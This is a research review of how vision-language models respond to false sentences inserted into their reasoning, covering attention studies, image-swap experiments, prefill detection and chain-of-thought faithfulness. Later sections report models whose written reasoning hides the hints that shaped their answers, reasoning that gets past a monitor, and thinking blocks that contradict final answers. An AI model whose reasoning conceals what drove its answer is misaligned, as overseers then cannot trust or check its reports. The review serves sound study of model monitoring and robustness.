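A model can follow a false sentence about a picture even when it can read the picture and still has it in context. Researchers have tested four explanations: the model may have stopped using the image, it may reuse what the text already contains, it may settle on an answer early and rarely revise it, or the visual evidence may affect the answer too weakly to outweigh the text. Some researchers only measured what happens inside a model, which shows correlation, because low attention to the image can accompany a wrong answer without causing it. Others deleted a sentence or overwrote an internal signal and found that the answer changed, which is causal evidence.

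### Attention to the image

The weights that attention gives to earlier tokens add up to 1 at each step. Every layer computes such a set of weights many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. To measure attention to an image, researchers add up the weights on the image tokens and average the sum over the heads. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, write this as

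S(l, t) = (1/H) · Σₕ Σᵥ A(l, h, t, v)

where H is the number of heads in layer l, v runs over the image tokens, and A is the weight that head h gives to image token v at step t.

The image's share of attention usually falls as a model reasons. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports a marked drop after about 20 percent of the response. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that part of the fall occurs because the number of image tokens stays fixed while the text grows. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attention head weights every token equally. With 800 image tokens and 200 text tokens, the image receives 80 percent of the attention. After the model writes another 3,000 tokens, the image receives 20 percent, even though the head still weights every token equally.

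A second measure avoids this problem by tracking where in the image the attention goes. *v1* (2025) divides the average attention inside a box around the relevant object by the average over the whole image. In TVC-7B, the model it examines, this ratio fell to about 0.8 by the middle of the response, meaning the object received less attention than an average part of the image.

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue that fading attention to the image causes errors, an effect they call visual forgetting. They interrupted the reasoning of three models at different points and made them answer immediately. Accuracy first rose with more reasoning, then levelled off or declined. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on vision, it fell more than 2 percent below its peak. In an example from Tian's conference slides, a model correctly counted four white cats when it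 stopped early, but counted five after describing the photograph at length.

Perception errors made up 55 percent of the errors in the full responses of Vision-R1, one of these models. In more than half of those cases, the model had given the correct answer at some earlier stopping point. This test is lenient, because a model that answers at many stopping points has many chances to be right once.

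Tian and colleagues also tried showing the model the image again at four points in its reasoning, which raised accuracy by about 1.5 percent over ordinary reasoning. Inserting reminders to look at the image helped less. This is causal evidence that seeing the image again helps, but the gain is small. Their published attention curve comes from a single example.

Fading attention to the image is a poor explanation for why a model accepts a false sentence at the very start of its reasoning. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found on four benchmarks that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens, so the model accepts the false sentence at about the time it attends to the image most.

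To measure attention at this stage, Lyu and colleagues fed four models' recorded responses back through the models and tracked image attention in four middle layers over the first 100 tokens after the false statement. The table shows the share of attention on the image, first in responses that recovered and then in responses that adopted the false claim.

| Model | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
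|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6.6%, 4.9% | 11.5%, 11.7% | 15.3%, 14.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 8.1%, 8.6% | 11.4%, 11.9% | 11.5%, 11.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 6.6%, 6.9% | 11.7%, 11.6% | 13.4%, 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 5.5%, 4.1% | 9.0%, 7.9% | 11.3%, 10.8% |

In nine of the twelve comparisons, the difference in image attention between recovering and adopting responses was small enough to be due to chance. In the other three (InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL on photographs, GLM-4.1V on mathematics), recovering responses had 30 to 36 percent more image attention. Adopting responses had at least 74 percent as much image attention as recovering ones in every comparison.

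The models also continued to attend to the right object. For 159 photograph questions, the researchers had a box around the object in question. In responses that adopted the false claim, attention per image patch was 1.5 times as dense inside the box as outside it for InternVL3.5 and 3.9 times as dense for MiMo-VL. In responses that recovered, the ratios were 3.1 and 3.8. Denser attention to the object therefore accompanied recovery in InternVL3.5 but not in MiMo-VL.

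Even where recovering responses show more attention to the image, the attention may be a result of recovery rather than its cause, since a model that has started to describe the black cap will attend to the cap as it writes. Doubling the weight of the image tokens in InternVL3.5 and MiMo-VL changed recovery from bare false statements by less than 3 points, which gives little support to the idea that attention causes recovery.

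Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on a token, but not what information it takes from it. To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct answer from the model's internal state at the end of the false statement. With ten possible answers, the probe was right about 34 percent of the time for InternVL3.5 and 40 percent for MiMo-VL. Guessing from the false answer alone would be right 29 percent of the time, and the researchers judge InternVL3.5's result no better than that. A simple classifier can therefore find little trace of the true attribute at the end of the false statement, although the image tokens may still carry it.

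The difference between recovery and adoption appears shortly after the inserted false statement. The researchers used a method called the logit lens to convert the models' intermediate states into word probabilities, then compared those of the correct and false answers. At the statement's last token, this comparison did not distinguish later recoveries from later adoptions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer. When averaged over the next 32 tokens, it distinguished them at every layer examined in InternVL3.5, but only in the last layers of MiMo-VL. These are correlations, but they suggest that much of the outcome depends on what the model does immediately after it reads the false statement.

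### Changing the image behind the text

Shi and colleagues used a method called VisualSwap to test models' reliance on earlier text. A model first reasons about one image. The researchers then keep its text but replace the image with a similar one that has a different correct answer, add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again", and let the model continue. They recompute the whole context with the new image, so only the model's own text still carries information about the old one.

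The 800 image pairs come from four benchmarks of mathematics and expert knowledge. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the relevant difference every time. In one pair, a purple cube becomes cyan, and a model that had said it would look again kept counting the cube as purple. The table shows accuracy for eight of the fifteen models. "Instruct" versions have ordinary instruction-following training, while "Thinking" versions have extra training in long reasoning.

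| Model | Normal accuracy | After the swap, model's own check | After the swap, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct | 48.4% | 21.4% | – |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Thinking | 69.8% | 27.4% | – |
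| ERNIE-4.5-VL Instruct | 63.3% | 29.0% | – |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL Thinking | 79.9% | 19.6% | – |

Each model's accuracy on the two sets of images differed by no more than 6.3 points, so the new images were not much harder and the earlier reasoning caused most of the loss. The models did worse as the researchers kept more of that reasoning. On one of the four benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking's accuracy fell from 93.5 percent with none of its earlier reasoning to 53.5 percent with half and 29.5 percent with all of it.

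In the last column, the researchers ended the model's response and added a new user message: "Check the image again and re-examine." The same image and misleading reasoning were still in the context, but the largest Thinking model's accuracy returned almost to normal, so a long context evidently does not make the image unusable. Neither part of the intervention works alone. The same model's accuracy was 37.9 percent with an empty user turn and 47.8 percent with a strongly worded warning inside its own response.

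Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. In one layer of the largest Thinking model, the image score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own check and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. The second rise is about twice as large, partly because the score started lower. In the eight layers reported for the two Thinking models, attention after the model's own check reached 77 to 99 percent of its level after the user's request. The largest model's accuracy, however, was 34 percent after its own check and 85 percent after the user's request. Such a small difference in attention seems unlikely to explain all of that gap.

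Attention does have some causal effect in this setting. Doubling the weights on the image tokens in every layer raised Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking from 36.6 to 54.8 percent and the Instruct version from 46.6 to 54.5. Lyu and colleagues saw almost no change from a similar intervention, but they used other models, changed only the middle layers, and tested one false sentence instead of a complete line of reasoning. Increasing the weight on the image also reduces the relative weight of the old text, so the gain may come from using the image more or from using the text less.

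Training probably included few or no responses in which the image changes halfway, so relying on an earlier description of the image would be reasonable. Still, the failure extended far beyond subtle changes. When the researchers substituted an unrelated image, Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking detected the swap in only 35.6 percent of cases after its own check, compared with 98.3 percent after a user's request.

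### The part of the text that models reuse

VisualSwap shows that earlier reasoning misleads models, but not which part of it does. A model could be copying its old answer or working from old observations such as "the angle is 60°". *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by deleting parts of the text. It used the same 800 image pairs with 16 models, and kept only pairs for which a model could answer correctly from either image alone.

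Their main measure is the model's preference between the correct answer for the current image, y, and the answer that fitted the old one, y⁻:

m = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y⁻)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of an answer, so a positive m favours the current image. The researchers then made three kinds of deletion and compared m with its value for the intact reasoning:

| Deleted from the earlier reasoning | Average change in m |
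|---|---|
| Observations, quantities and deductions that support the old answer | +2.07 |
| The same amount of other text | +0.06 |
| The stated final answer | +0.07 |

For a one-token answer, an increase of 2.07 multiplies the odds in favour of the current image by about eight. Deleting the supporting evidence also changed the models' written answers, raising the share of correct answers by 45 points and lowering the share of old answers by 64 points. Because only the text changed, these results are causal evidence, and the comparison with other text of equal length rules out the explanation that a shorter context is easier.

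Models therefore reach the old answer again from the old premises rather than just copying it, because deleting the final answer makes little difference as long as the evidence remains. An inserted statement such as "The cap is red" is one such premise. However, the category that Fan and colleagues deleted also includes late deductions that may be only one step from the answer, so the result does not show that a single false observation would have the same effect.

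The effect also occurs when the image never changes. Fan and colleagues collected errors that four Qwen3-VL models made in ordinary use and asked the models to try again. The models corrected 21 to 42 percent of the errors with the faulty reasoning still in the context, and 46 to 61 percent without it. This comparison is closer than the image swap to what happens when a model misreads a picture and then builds on the mistake.

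In a further test, the researchers asked the question again and blocked the new response from attending to the old reasoning. Across five Qwen models, the share of answers that fitted the old image fell from 39.2 to 3.7 percent, and correct answers rose from 35.3 to 53.6 percent, so access to the old text is a cause of the old answers. But about 43 percent of responses were neither correct nor fitted to the old image, although the models had solved all these questions unaided. Apparently, either the block disrupts the models in some other way, or removing the old text is not enough to make them read the new image properly.

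Old text can still influence a model after the model has corrected its answer. In cases where a model had overruled its earlier reasoning, Fan and colleagues deleted the evidence from its new, correct reasoning. When the model continued, it returned to the old answer in 69 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent when the new evidence was left in place. For models that had never seen the old reasoning, the same deletion raised the rate of that answer only from 1 to 7 percent. A correction seems to work by adding stronger opposing text. This fits the earlier finding that answers tend to follow a later claim that contradicts the first.

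### Early commitment to an answer

Another possibility is that models choose an answer almost at once and that the reasoning only supports it. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and general science. They cut off the reasoning after every step, added "Answer:" and recorded the probability of each option.

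Correct and incorrect responses usually diverged early. In the incorrect ones, the probability of the wrong option stayed high or rose as the reasoning continued. Many models already favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. The researchers call this answer inertia. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger models, which commit to an answer early and then fit their reasoning to it.

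Inertia is not complete, and training affects it. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured correction with a quantity called net gain:

net gain = (share of initially wrong answers that become right) − (share of initially right answers that become wrong)

If reasoning corrected 40 percent of a model's initial errors and made 10 percent of its initially correct answers wrong, the net gain would be 0.3. Models trained to reason gained more than models with ordinary instruction training. On mathematics, the reasoning models' accuracy rose steadily as they used more of their reasoning, while the instruction-trained models' accuracy changed little. In Qwen3-VL's reasoning versions, gains were largest when the text contained most of the problem and smallest when the image contained all of it.

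These results are correlational, because the researchers did not change a model's first preference to see whether the final answer would change too. An early preference and the later reasoning may agree only because both depend on the same reading of the image. The earlier study of Qwen2.5-VL's errors also found less early commitment. In about two thirds of those errors, the model settled on the wrong option only in the second half of its reasoning.

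Inertia by itself also does not predict that inserted statements will succeed. If a model's first preference came from the picture, inertia should protect the correct answer on questions the model finds easy. Inertia can explain why a model adopts an inserted statement only if the statement replaces that first preference or arrives before the model has formed one. Once the model has begun to reason from "The cap is red", the same tendency would help preserve the mistake.

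### The route from the image to the answer

A model might also read the image correctly but lose the information before it answers. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, traced this failure in eleven open models with eight different architectures. They used images that contradict what a model expects from its training, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of the typical parrot, and did not insert false statements. Each model completed a sentence about the picture, and the researchers measured whether it preferred "eagle" or "parrot". In their main set, models preferred the word that matched the image in 64 to 82 percent of conflicts, depending on the model.

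The researchers first edited the pictures. Blurring only the object that contradicts the expectation clearly weakened the preference for the correct answer, while removing the colour from an area of the same size elsewhere hardly affected it. When they blurred the whole picture and then restored only the object, the nine models tested followed the image 10 to 35 percentage points more often. These edits show that the answer depends on the object itself. But sharpening the object in a clear picture did not help, which suggests that the models could already see it well enough.

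To trace how visual evidence moves through the model, the researchers ran it on the original picture and on a grey copy. They then replaced part of the first run's internal activity with the corresponding activity from the second. If this weakened the preference for the correct answer as much as the grey picture itself did, the replaced part was carrying the evidence. The evidence was at the positions of the image tokens in early layers and at the position where the model produces its answer in later layers. The shift occurred 53 to 74 percent of the way through the network in all eleven models.

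A small group of attention heads writes much of this evidence into the answer. On seven of the eight architectures, disabling the top 20 heads reversed 4 to 25 percent of the answers that had followed the image, usually far more than disabling random heads did. Amplifying them restored the image-based answer in only 12 to 33 percent of the cases where the model had followed its expectation, so the image's influence is easier to remove than to restore. The models used the same route when the image matched their expectations, so they do not seem to have a separate mechanism for conflicts.

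This is strong causal evidence about learned expectations, but inserted statements may work differently. A learned expectation is stored in the model's weights, whereas a sentence such as "The cap is red" adds tokens to the context, and attention can copy the word "red" directly from them. Vankadaru and DuTell's models also completed a sentence without reasoning first. Visual evidence might follow the same path through the model in both cases and differ only in what it competes with at the end. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the overwriting experiment with a false sentence in the thinking block.

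### Weighing a sentence against the picture

An ideal observer would weigh the two sources by their reliability. The earlier calculation for a user's claim also applies to a sentence in the reasoning if the cap is either black or red, both colours are equally likely beforehand, and the two sources make errors independently. In a hypothetical case, a visual reading that is right 99 percent of the time gives "black" and a written note that is right 90 percent of the time gives "red". The odds are 99 to 1 for the reading and 9 to 1 for the note, which together favour black by 11 to 1, a probability of about 92 percent. An observer that always chose the likelier answer would recover every time, and one that chose in proportion to the odds would recover in about 92 percent of cases.

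The ten models in Lyu and colleagues' study recovered only 47.5 percent of the time on the photograph questions they had answered with at least 99 percent confidence, and they adopted the false claim equally often. If the models chose in proportion to the odds, this even split would mean they treated the injected sentence as about as reliable as their own reading of the photograph. Recovery rates varied widely across models, from 11 percent for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 83 percent for Gemma-4-26B.

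Recovery was also no higher on these near-certain questions than on capable questions overall. In MiMo-VL-7B, it fell from 57 percent on all capable questions to 37 percent on the near-certain ones. This is harder to reconcile with a model weighing the sources by reliability, since such a model should have rejected false sentences more often when its own reading was more certain.

Vankadaru and DuTell did find that clarity matters when an image conflicts with a learned expectation. They modelled the choice as

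log-odds that the image wins = a · log(clarity) − b · (strength of the expectation) + c

In ten of the eleven models, clearer images and weaker expectations each made the model more likely to follow the image, and the two effects added up. This resembles the calculation for the cap, which becomes a subtraction if each factor is written as a logarithm (4.6 for the reading minus 2.2 for the note). But clarity and expectation together explained only 3 to 10 percent of the variation between individual cases, so both studies leave most of that variation unexplained.

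The comparison with the ideal observer also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The 99 percent is the model's own confidence, which can exceed its reliability. If the reading were right only 90 percent of the time, the odds against a 90 percent reliable note would be even. The note's reliability is also uncertain, and if a model's own sentences about easy photographs are normally right 99 percent of the time, an even split is reasonable under normal conditions, though harmful in the experiment.

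For a similar reason, it is doubtful that looking at the image again gives an independent check on the text. A model normally bases its own sentence about a cap on the same image it would use to check that sentence, so a second look would often repeat the first error. This does not apply to an inserted sentence, because its error has nothing to do with how well the model sees the cap.

The calculation also assumes that the model reads the image again and compares what it finds with the sentence. Fan and colleagues' deletions suggest that models often continue from a written premise instead. If so, the 47.5 percent would mainly measure how often a model obtains the visual fact again, rather than how much weight it then gives that fact. The much higher recovery from written passages, which already state the fact in words, would fit this account.

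## Whether models notice the inserted text and report its influence

Current models only sometimes recognise that a sentence in their reasoning was inserted, and their written reasoning only sometimes shows that the sentence shaped the answer. Recognising the insertion would give a model reason to check the sentence against the image, and mentioning its influence in the written reasoning would give readers reason to distrust the answer.

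### Detecting and resisting altered reasoning

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish their own text from text that someone else placed in their turn. They used 1,527 harmless choices without images, such as indie or blockbuster games, because a model that refuses to continue a plan for fraud may be reacting to the fraud rather than to who wrote it. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option in all seven rewordings. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test.

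The researchers then wrote text into the model's turn that argued for one of the options. It was either a piece of reasoning cut off in mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier answer. The model continued from there, and the researchers recorded two things:

- *Detection*: when asked afterwards whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, the model answers "not me".
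- *Resistance*: the model's final position differs from the one that the inserted text supports.

They report detection as balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 percent:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of altered texts flagged + share of unaltered texts accepted)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6 percent on altered reasoning that argued against its usual preference. It never flagged unaltered text, so the score means that it flagged about 35 percent of the altered reasoning and missed the rest. It resisted in 48.6 percent of cases. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

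| | Resisted | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as inserted | 24% | 11% |
| Not flagged | 25% | 40% |

Claude resisted altered reasoning about 69 percent of the time when it flagged the alteration and 38 percent of the time when it did not. Detection and resistance were therefore related in this case, though perhaps only because the question about authorship came last. A model that had just reasoned its way back to its usual choice could take that reversal as a clue that the reasoning had been altered. Across all models and kinds of insertion, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. When the inserted text was the opening of an answer, Claude flagged it but followed it anyway in 28 percent of cases. When the inserted text was a complete earlier answer, Claude did this in only 4 percent of cases and resisted the text without flagging it in 28 percent.

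Detecting inserted reasoning and resisting its influence depend on different features of the text. Models tend to flag text that does not sound like their own. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but did not consistently resist it more. They flagged it less often when it imitated their own responses.

Resistance depends mainly on whether the inserted text agrees with the model's usual choice. In all eight models, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text argued against that choice than when it argued for it. Part of this difference comes from how resistance is measured, because a model can resist text that supports its usual choice only by abandoning that choice. The effect on detection was much smaller. Of the four models that detected inserted text better than chance, three flagged opposing text more readily,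 with odds 1.7 to 3.7 times higher. A model can evidently return to its usual answer without recognising that anyone altered its text.

The 35 percent figure is a low estimate of what Claude can detect, because the model had to give its verdict without reasoning first. With Wang and colleagues' most helpful prompting, Claude flagged 95 percent of the altered reasoning. Warning models in advance raised both detection and resistance, but it also made them flag unaltered text. The test was also limited because the researchers could not write into Claude's real thinking block, so they put the altered "reasoning" in a marked block within its visible response.

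These results suggest that a model would seldom flag a sentence like "The cap is red", because it is too short to have much style. The model might still return to the right answer if seeing a black cap works like a stable preference, but the 47.5 percent recovery on photographs that models read with near certainty suggests that it often does not.

### How models react to text they did not write

A model may also react to foreign text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such reactions in the model's uncertainty about its next token. They measured this uncertainty as entropy:

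H = −Σ p(w) · log p(w)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are plausible.

Five chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all five sets of answers as though they were its own turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the pattern cannot be due to one model writing unusually predictable prose. The version of Llama-3.1-70B without chat training did not show this pattern. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

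Part of the explanation is surprise, or how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's prediction. G. and Lindsey found a pattern of internal activity that tracks surprise, and pushing it towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction. This is causal evidence that a model registers text it would have been unlikely to write. If a model has correctly identified the colour of a black cap in a photograph, "The cap is red" should be such a text.

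Models use a different mechanism to report a prefill to a user. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B open questions such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and began its answer with words about a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". They then asked whether someone had prefilled the answer. In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

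To find the source of this verdict, they replaced the model's stored representation of the open question with that of a specific one, "Describe haggis". The prefilled answer now matched what the model appeared to have been planning, and the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas tested, the opposite swap made the model report a prefill where there was none, at some point in the response. Both swaps worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with its earlier plan only when someone asks.

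The researchers also split the effect of the swap into a part along the model's internal patterns for surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. So a model can become less certain after an inserted sentence without that uncertainty affecting its report. This evidence comes from one model and short text prompts. A false visual detail also differs from an unplanned topic, because a model that has not yet settled on the colour of a cap may have no plan to compare the sentence with.

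### Early tests of whether reasoning reveals an influence

Most researchers who study disclosure plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it in its written reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in several ways, such as by making "(A)" the right answer in every worked example. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

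In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it did not, the model might have reached its answer independently of the text. The results varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

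Reasoning models disclosed the influence more often, but still not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models hints and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

When a hint in the prompt influences a model's answer, reasoning that omits the hint hides that influence. An inserted statement is already visible in the reasoning, but readers cannot see that someone else wrote it or that the image contradicts it.

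### Cues in text and cues in images

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) extended the disclosure test to vision-language models in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their main experiment used 100 questions about which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. Each question had one version with a cue favouring the right answer and another with the cue favouring the wrong one. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object and the left-right arrangement of the objects.

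The researchers selected pairs in which the model answered correctly with a helpful cue and wrongly with a misleading one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then classified the reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning but dismissing it, or omitting it. The researchers counted the cue as disclosed only if the reasoning openly relied on it.

Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning (Alibaba's QVQ, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini) disclosed the cues far more often than the other models did. The other models' disclosure rate was practically zero, even when a cue affected them strongly. But the reasoning models disclosed image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned box thickness or object positions. Models did not disclose cues more often when given worked examples in which the cue always marked the right answer. o4-mini provides only a summary of its reasoning, so some disclosures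 may be missing from the data.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models disclose cues that would be reasonable to use. Results from two further datasets fit this idea. When models classified birds as land or water birds, all of them acknowledged, at significant rates, using the background. When they judged whether a celebrity's hair was blond, none reported using gender, although many mentioned it. The researchers say they have no theory to explain the difference.

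Some reasoning showed the cue's influence without mentioning it. In one response, the model described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that "the refrigerator is indeed closer". Such sudden reversals were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so they could serve as a warning sign. But they were less frequent with image cues, which models also disclose least.

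### Reasoning that looks visual but follows text

A fluent description of an image is weak evidence that the image determined the answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems that appeared entirely inside an image. The only informative text in the prompt was a misleading hint, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." They used only problems that the model solved in more than half of ten attempts without a hint, and measured the hint's effect as

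total effect = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

The professor's hint influenced answers more than a user's tentative guess did. A separate model, the monitor, then read the reasoning under two sets of instructions. In one, it was told there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it only judged whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. The score combines how often the monitor catches a real influence with how often it correctly finds none. Perfect monitoring scores 1, and guessing scores 0.25.

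Which monitor instructions worked better depended on the model under test. Qwen2.5-VL, which has ordinary instruction training, seldom mentioned the hint, but its short reasoning often failed to match the image, so the monitor could infer that it had relied on text. The thinking versions of Qwen3-VL mentioned the hint more often, which helped a monitor instructed to look for hints. A monitor not told about hints did worse because these models' longer reasoning described the picture in a way that convincingly supported the hinted answer.

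Two other monitors showed the same weakness. InternVL3-38B scored lower than the original monitor at judging text against the image, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original in a smaller check. The two groups of tested models come from different generations of Qwen, so reasoning training may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

Someone monitoring a deployed model usually does not know which sentence, if any, was inserted. A sentence such as "Looking at the image, the cap is red" would make this harder to tell because it reads like an observation.

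### Unmentioned influences can still pass through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Any short written account leaves out some of the computation behind an answer, but the steps it includes can still have produced that answer.

Suppose a hint in a geometry problem favours answer B. The model never mentions the hint, but it writes that an angle is 60° when the diagram shows 50°, and derives B from that. If the hint acted by causing the misreading, the model would still answer B with the hint removed and the written reasoning kept. The hint would have influenced the answer through the written reasoning, and a reader could find the error by checking the angle.

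Causal mediation analysis, the method that Zaman and Srivastava use, separates this route from a direct one. Write A(h, r) for the probability of the hinted answer given prompt h and reasoning r. Let h₁ be the prompt with the hint and h₀ the prompt without it, and let r₁ and r₀ be the reasoning that the model writes in each case. Then, on average over many runs,

effect through the reasoning = A(h₀, r₁) − A(h₀, r₀)

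direct effect = A(h₁, r₀) − A(h₀, r₀)

The formula for the first effect leaves the hint out of the prompt and changes only the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints could affect answers through the reasoning even when the reasoning did not mention them. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful by other measures. Letting models generate more text also made them mention hints much more often, in up to 90 percent of cases in some settings.

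The objection is convincing about the definition of faithfulness, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to supervise a model. In the geometry example, nothing in the reasoning suggests an error, and the reader can catch it only by measuring the angle. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues show that such reasoning can get past a monitor in practice. The reasoning may have carried the influence while looking like an ordinary reading of the picture.

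Because researchers insert the false sentence into the thinking block themselves, a change in the answer from "black" to "red" is enough to show that the written reasoning affected it. The open question is what the model writes when the inserted sentence does not change the answer.

### Silent recovery

Most models that overcome a false statement never mention that it is false. Claude and Gemini independently labelled a sample of 3,000 responses from Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, 100 for each combination of model and domain. Every response began with a false statement, and 1,996 ended with the correct answer. The labels for those 1,996 were as follows.

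| What the reasoning does | Labelled by Claude | Labelled by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true fact without mentioning the false statement | 60.7% | 54.7% |
| States that the false statement contradicts the image | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Builds on the false statement, although the final answer does not | 14.3% | 14.1% |

The researchers call the behaviour in the first row silent recovery, as in MiMo-VL's correct solution of 2⁸ = 4ˣ. The two labellers agreed on 89.5 percent of all labels but less often on whether a recovery was silent or explicit, so the exact split is uncertain. Even Gemma-4-26B, which recovered most often, explicitly corrected the statement in only 19 percent of its recoveries according to Claude and 32 percent according to Gemini.

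The model noted a conflict with the image even less often when it adopted the false answer. Of 740 such responses, Claude counted 18 that did so, and Gemini counted 54. A monitor that searched for expressions of doubt would therefore miss nearly all the failures and mostly flag responses in which the model had already corrected itself.

A model that does not comment on the inserted statement may have compared it with the image without writing the comparison down, or it may have described the image as it normally would and never used the statement. Both produce the same text, so the lack of comment does not show that the model failed to check. In either case, the reasoning contains two incompatible claims about the image and no explanation of why the model preferred one.

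### Reasoning that ends with one answer and a response that gives another

Models sometimes also recover after the thinking block has reached the wrong conclusion. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based program to compare the answer stated in the thinking block with the final answer in all 24,451 responses to capable items with a false statement. The thinking block committed to the false answer in 2,914 of them, but the final answer was still correct in 742 of those (25.5 percent).

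| Model | Thinking block commits to the false answer | Final answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 651 | 290 (44.5%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 627 | 179 (28.5%) |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 506 | 16 (3.2%) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 334 | 86 (25.7%) |
| All ten models | 2,914 | 742 (25.5%) |

MiMo-VL and InternVL3.5 account for 469 of the 742 cases. Typically, the model restarts the task after the thinking block and answers from the image, so a monitor that reads only the thinking block would miss the correction. Only 22 responses showed the reverse, where the model committed to the correct answer in its thinking block and then gave the false one.

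These counts are lower bounds, because only 34 percent of the thinking blocks contained an explicit answer that the program could extract. The labellers used a looser criterion, so they found that about 14 percent of correct answers followed reasoning built on the false statement.

Zhao and colleagues found the same mismatch in the five models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model judged whether the conclusion in the thinking block matched the final answer. Two other judges repeated the work, and all three agreed on 89 to 94 percent of examples, depending on the dataset. Many of the correct answers that followed false reasoning contradicted the thinking block. In one example, the model asserts the false claim to the end of its thinking block and then picks the correct option. The models that best resisted false reasoning were also the least consistent between thinking block and answer,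 even on questions without any false text.

The researchers call this property faithfulness, by which they mean only that the reasoning and the answer match. A match does not show that the reasoning determined the answer, because a model could choose its answer first, as research on answer inertia describes, and then write reasoning to fit it. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that the stated conclusion did not determine the answer.

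Another of their tests helps explain how a model's answer can be unaffected by its written reasoning. They gave each model a finished thinking block that contained only a filler remark, so it had to answer without reasoning. In 23 of 25 comparisons between models and datasets, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In the other two, it rose by 5 and 6 points. These models can evidently answer most of the spatial questions without writing anything first, and they may still be able to do so when the written reasoning is false. They were less certain without reasoning, which suggests that reasoning normally raises their confidence more than it improves their answers.

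False captions caused less inconsistency than false reasoning. A model can ignore a caption and describe the image correctly, but false reasoning is already part of the text that the judge compares with the answer, so the test itself produces some of the inconsistency. The proprietary models were much more consistent than the open ones, though for them the false reasoning had to go in the prompt, which may have made it easier to reject as not their own.

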